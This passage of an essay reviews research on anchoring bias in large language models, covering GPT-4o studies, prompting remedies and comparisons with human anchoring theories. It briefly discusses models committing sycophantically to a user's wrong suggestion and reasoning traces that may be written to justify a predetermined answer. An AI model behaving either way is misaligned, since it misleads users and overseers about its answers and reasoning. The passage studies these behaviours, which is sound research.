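Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, were more pessimistic about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from Yasseri and Reher's forecasting game. Twelve of these came with a prediction from the game, such as 60 or 76 °F for the temperature in Ottawa. Based on their tables, the median shift in GPT-4o's answers was about 96 percent of the gap between the low and high predictions. It was 94 percent when the model reasoned step by step, 86 percent when it reflected on its answer, and 97 percent when the prompt told it to ignore the prediction.

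Someone else's forecast is useful evidence, so a model that follows it isn't necessarily biased. Following it is harder to justify when the model has been told to ignore it.

Lou and Sun also report that the stronger models were anchored more consistently than GPT-3.5, meaning that their answers shifted in the expected direction more often. Nine of the 11 reversals came from GPT-3.5, whose answers varied much more between runs. This need not contradict the other studies, because a model can shift in the expected direction more often without shifting further. The studies also compare different kinds of models, since GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in general ability, whereas QwQ differs from Qwen2.5 mainly in its training to reason at length.

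Showing both predictions was the only remedy that partly worked. With 60 and 76 °F in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 68.5 on average, close to the 68 it gave with neither. But 68 is also the midpoint of 60 and 76, so the model may have averaged the two anchors.

Models can adjust when a prompt spells out the steps. In a pilot by Jhang, GPT-4o-mini read stories that contained a base rate and some new evidence, then estimated a probability. One prompt told it to write down a starting probability, the shift that the evidence called for, and a final estimate. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points with this prompt, compared with 10.9 when it answered directly. The pilot had only four problems per condition. It is also limited because the prompt told the model to adjust, just as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment told people to adjust.

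### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Even a trace that goes from 114 to 60 to 20 might not show how the model arrived at 20. The model could have been set to answer 20 from the start and written plausible steps leading to it. Those steps can influence the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of its input, but finding out whether they did in a given case requires a test.

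An experimenter could interrupt the reasoning after each candidate value and require an immediate answer, much like a deadline in a human experiment. If the answers start near 114 and fall towards 20 as the interruption comes later, the written steps probably matter. If the model already answers 20 before it has written any steps, they don't explain the estimate. The experimenter could also change the 60 to 40 and see whether the final answer changes.

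In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026) used a related method to find the sentences at which reasoning models commit to a user's wrong suggestion. (Their "anchors" are these sentences, not numbers.) They analysed more than 200,000 alternative continuations from four models, and linear probes detected the sentences with 74 to 85 percent balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50. Researchers can therefore locate a commitment within a trace, but nobody seems to have done the same for the numbers in an anchored estimate.

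### The closest human theories

If insufficient adjustment doesn't fit well, other theories of human anchoring may fit better. Carrying the anchor's tokens over to the answer resembles *numeric priming*, since the numeral itself influences the answer in both cases. A shifted representation could resemble it too, if 114 makes large quantities in general more likely. Jhang's pilot slightly favours an influence from the numeral itself. When GPT-4o-mini gave its estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the difference between its estimates after high and low irrelevant anchors shrank from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, again with only four problems per condition.

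The analogy between people and models does not extend to memory. A person has to notice a number and remember it, which may be why incidental anchors have such fragile effects in people. A model's attention heads can attend to the 114 while generating every token of the answer, as long as the number remains in the prompt.

A shifted representation differs from *scale distortion*, though the two seem similar. According to scale distortion, people's idea of the giraffe stays the same and only their use of pounds changes. In a model, the equivalent would be an unchanged internal estimate that later layers turn into a different number. To distinguish the two, one could ask the model to name an animal that weighs as much as a pelican. A shifted estimate should lead to a heavier animal, while a distorted scale should make no difference.

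Huang and colleagues compare their results with *selective accessibility*, the theory that an anchor brings matching facts to mind. They suggest that "higher", "lower" and the anchor activate related information in the early layers. Their patching shows that these tokens affect the answer, but not that they change which facts the model retrieves. The human theory lacks this kind of evidence too. For models, one example would be finding that a high anchor makes the model more likely to recall the largest species of pelican. Researchers could start with written reasoning, where they could count the facts that point each way.

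The paper also compares reasoning prompts to slow, deliberate thinking that corrects a quick intuition. But a model produces each word of its reasoning with the same kind of forward pass it uses for an immediate answer, so it has no separate system for deliberation.

Learned co-occurrence is closest to *rational inference*, in which people treat the number in a question as a hint. One of Bose's results counts against a purely social version, in which the model defers to whoever asked the question. A sentence describing gpt-oss-120B as skeptical and independent-minded eliminated its conformity to a group that gave wrong answers, but lowered its index for invented commodities only from 0.95 to 0.90.

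Training rewards a language model for predicting text. If the people who wrote that text were anchored, an accurate prediction of their next number will be anchored too. A model can therefore make a rational inference about what someone would write and still give a poor estimate of a quantity such as a pelican's weight.

### Why similar indices don't show a shared process

Suppose the unanchored estimate is 10 and the anchors are 4 and 16. Three quite different processes give the same index:

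| Process | Estimate after 4 | Estimate after 16 | Index | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the anchor and cover half the distance to 10 | 7 | 13 | 0.5 | Less anchoring |
| Average the anchor with 10 | 7 | 13 | 0.5 | None |
| Copy the anchor on half the questions and ignore it on the rest | 4 or 10 | 16 or 10 | 0.5 on average | None |

This can easily happen with real data. Bose found a median index of 0 for real quantities and 0.95 for invented ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give gpt-oss-120B an average of about 0.48, close to the 0.49 that Jacowitz and Kahneman found in people. Yet Bose found no sign that the model partly relies on anchors the way people do.

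A difference in the index is no better as evidence that the processes differ. Lou and Sun report an index of about 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for people playing the same game, and conclude that people are easier to influence. Two groups of people could differ by that much because one knew more about the questions.

Results from models show that anchoring doesn't require deliberate adjustment. In the experiment by Owusu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write any intermediate values. Its average answer still moved by 14 percent of the range of options after a low anchor from the slot machine and by 20 percent after a high one. So a person's anchored estimate is not, by itself, evidence that they started at the anchor and worked away from it.

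This argument has two limits. The layers might do something like adjustment within the single pass, and only readings from intermediate layers could show whether they do. Models also learn from what people write, so they may reproduce the results of human adjustment without going through the steps.
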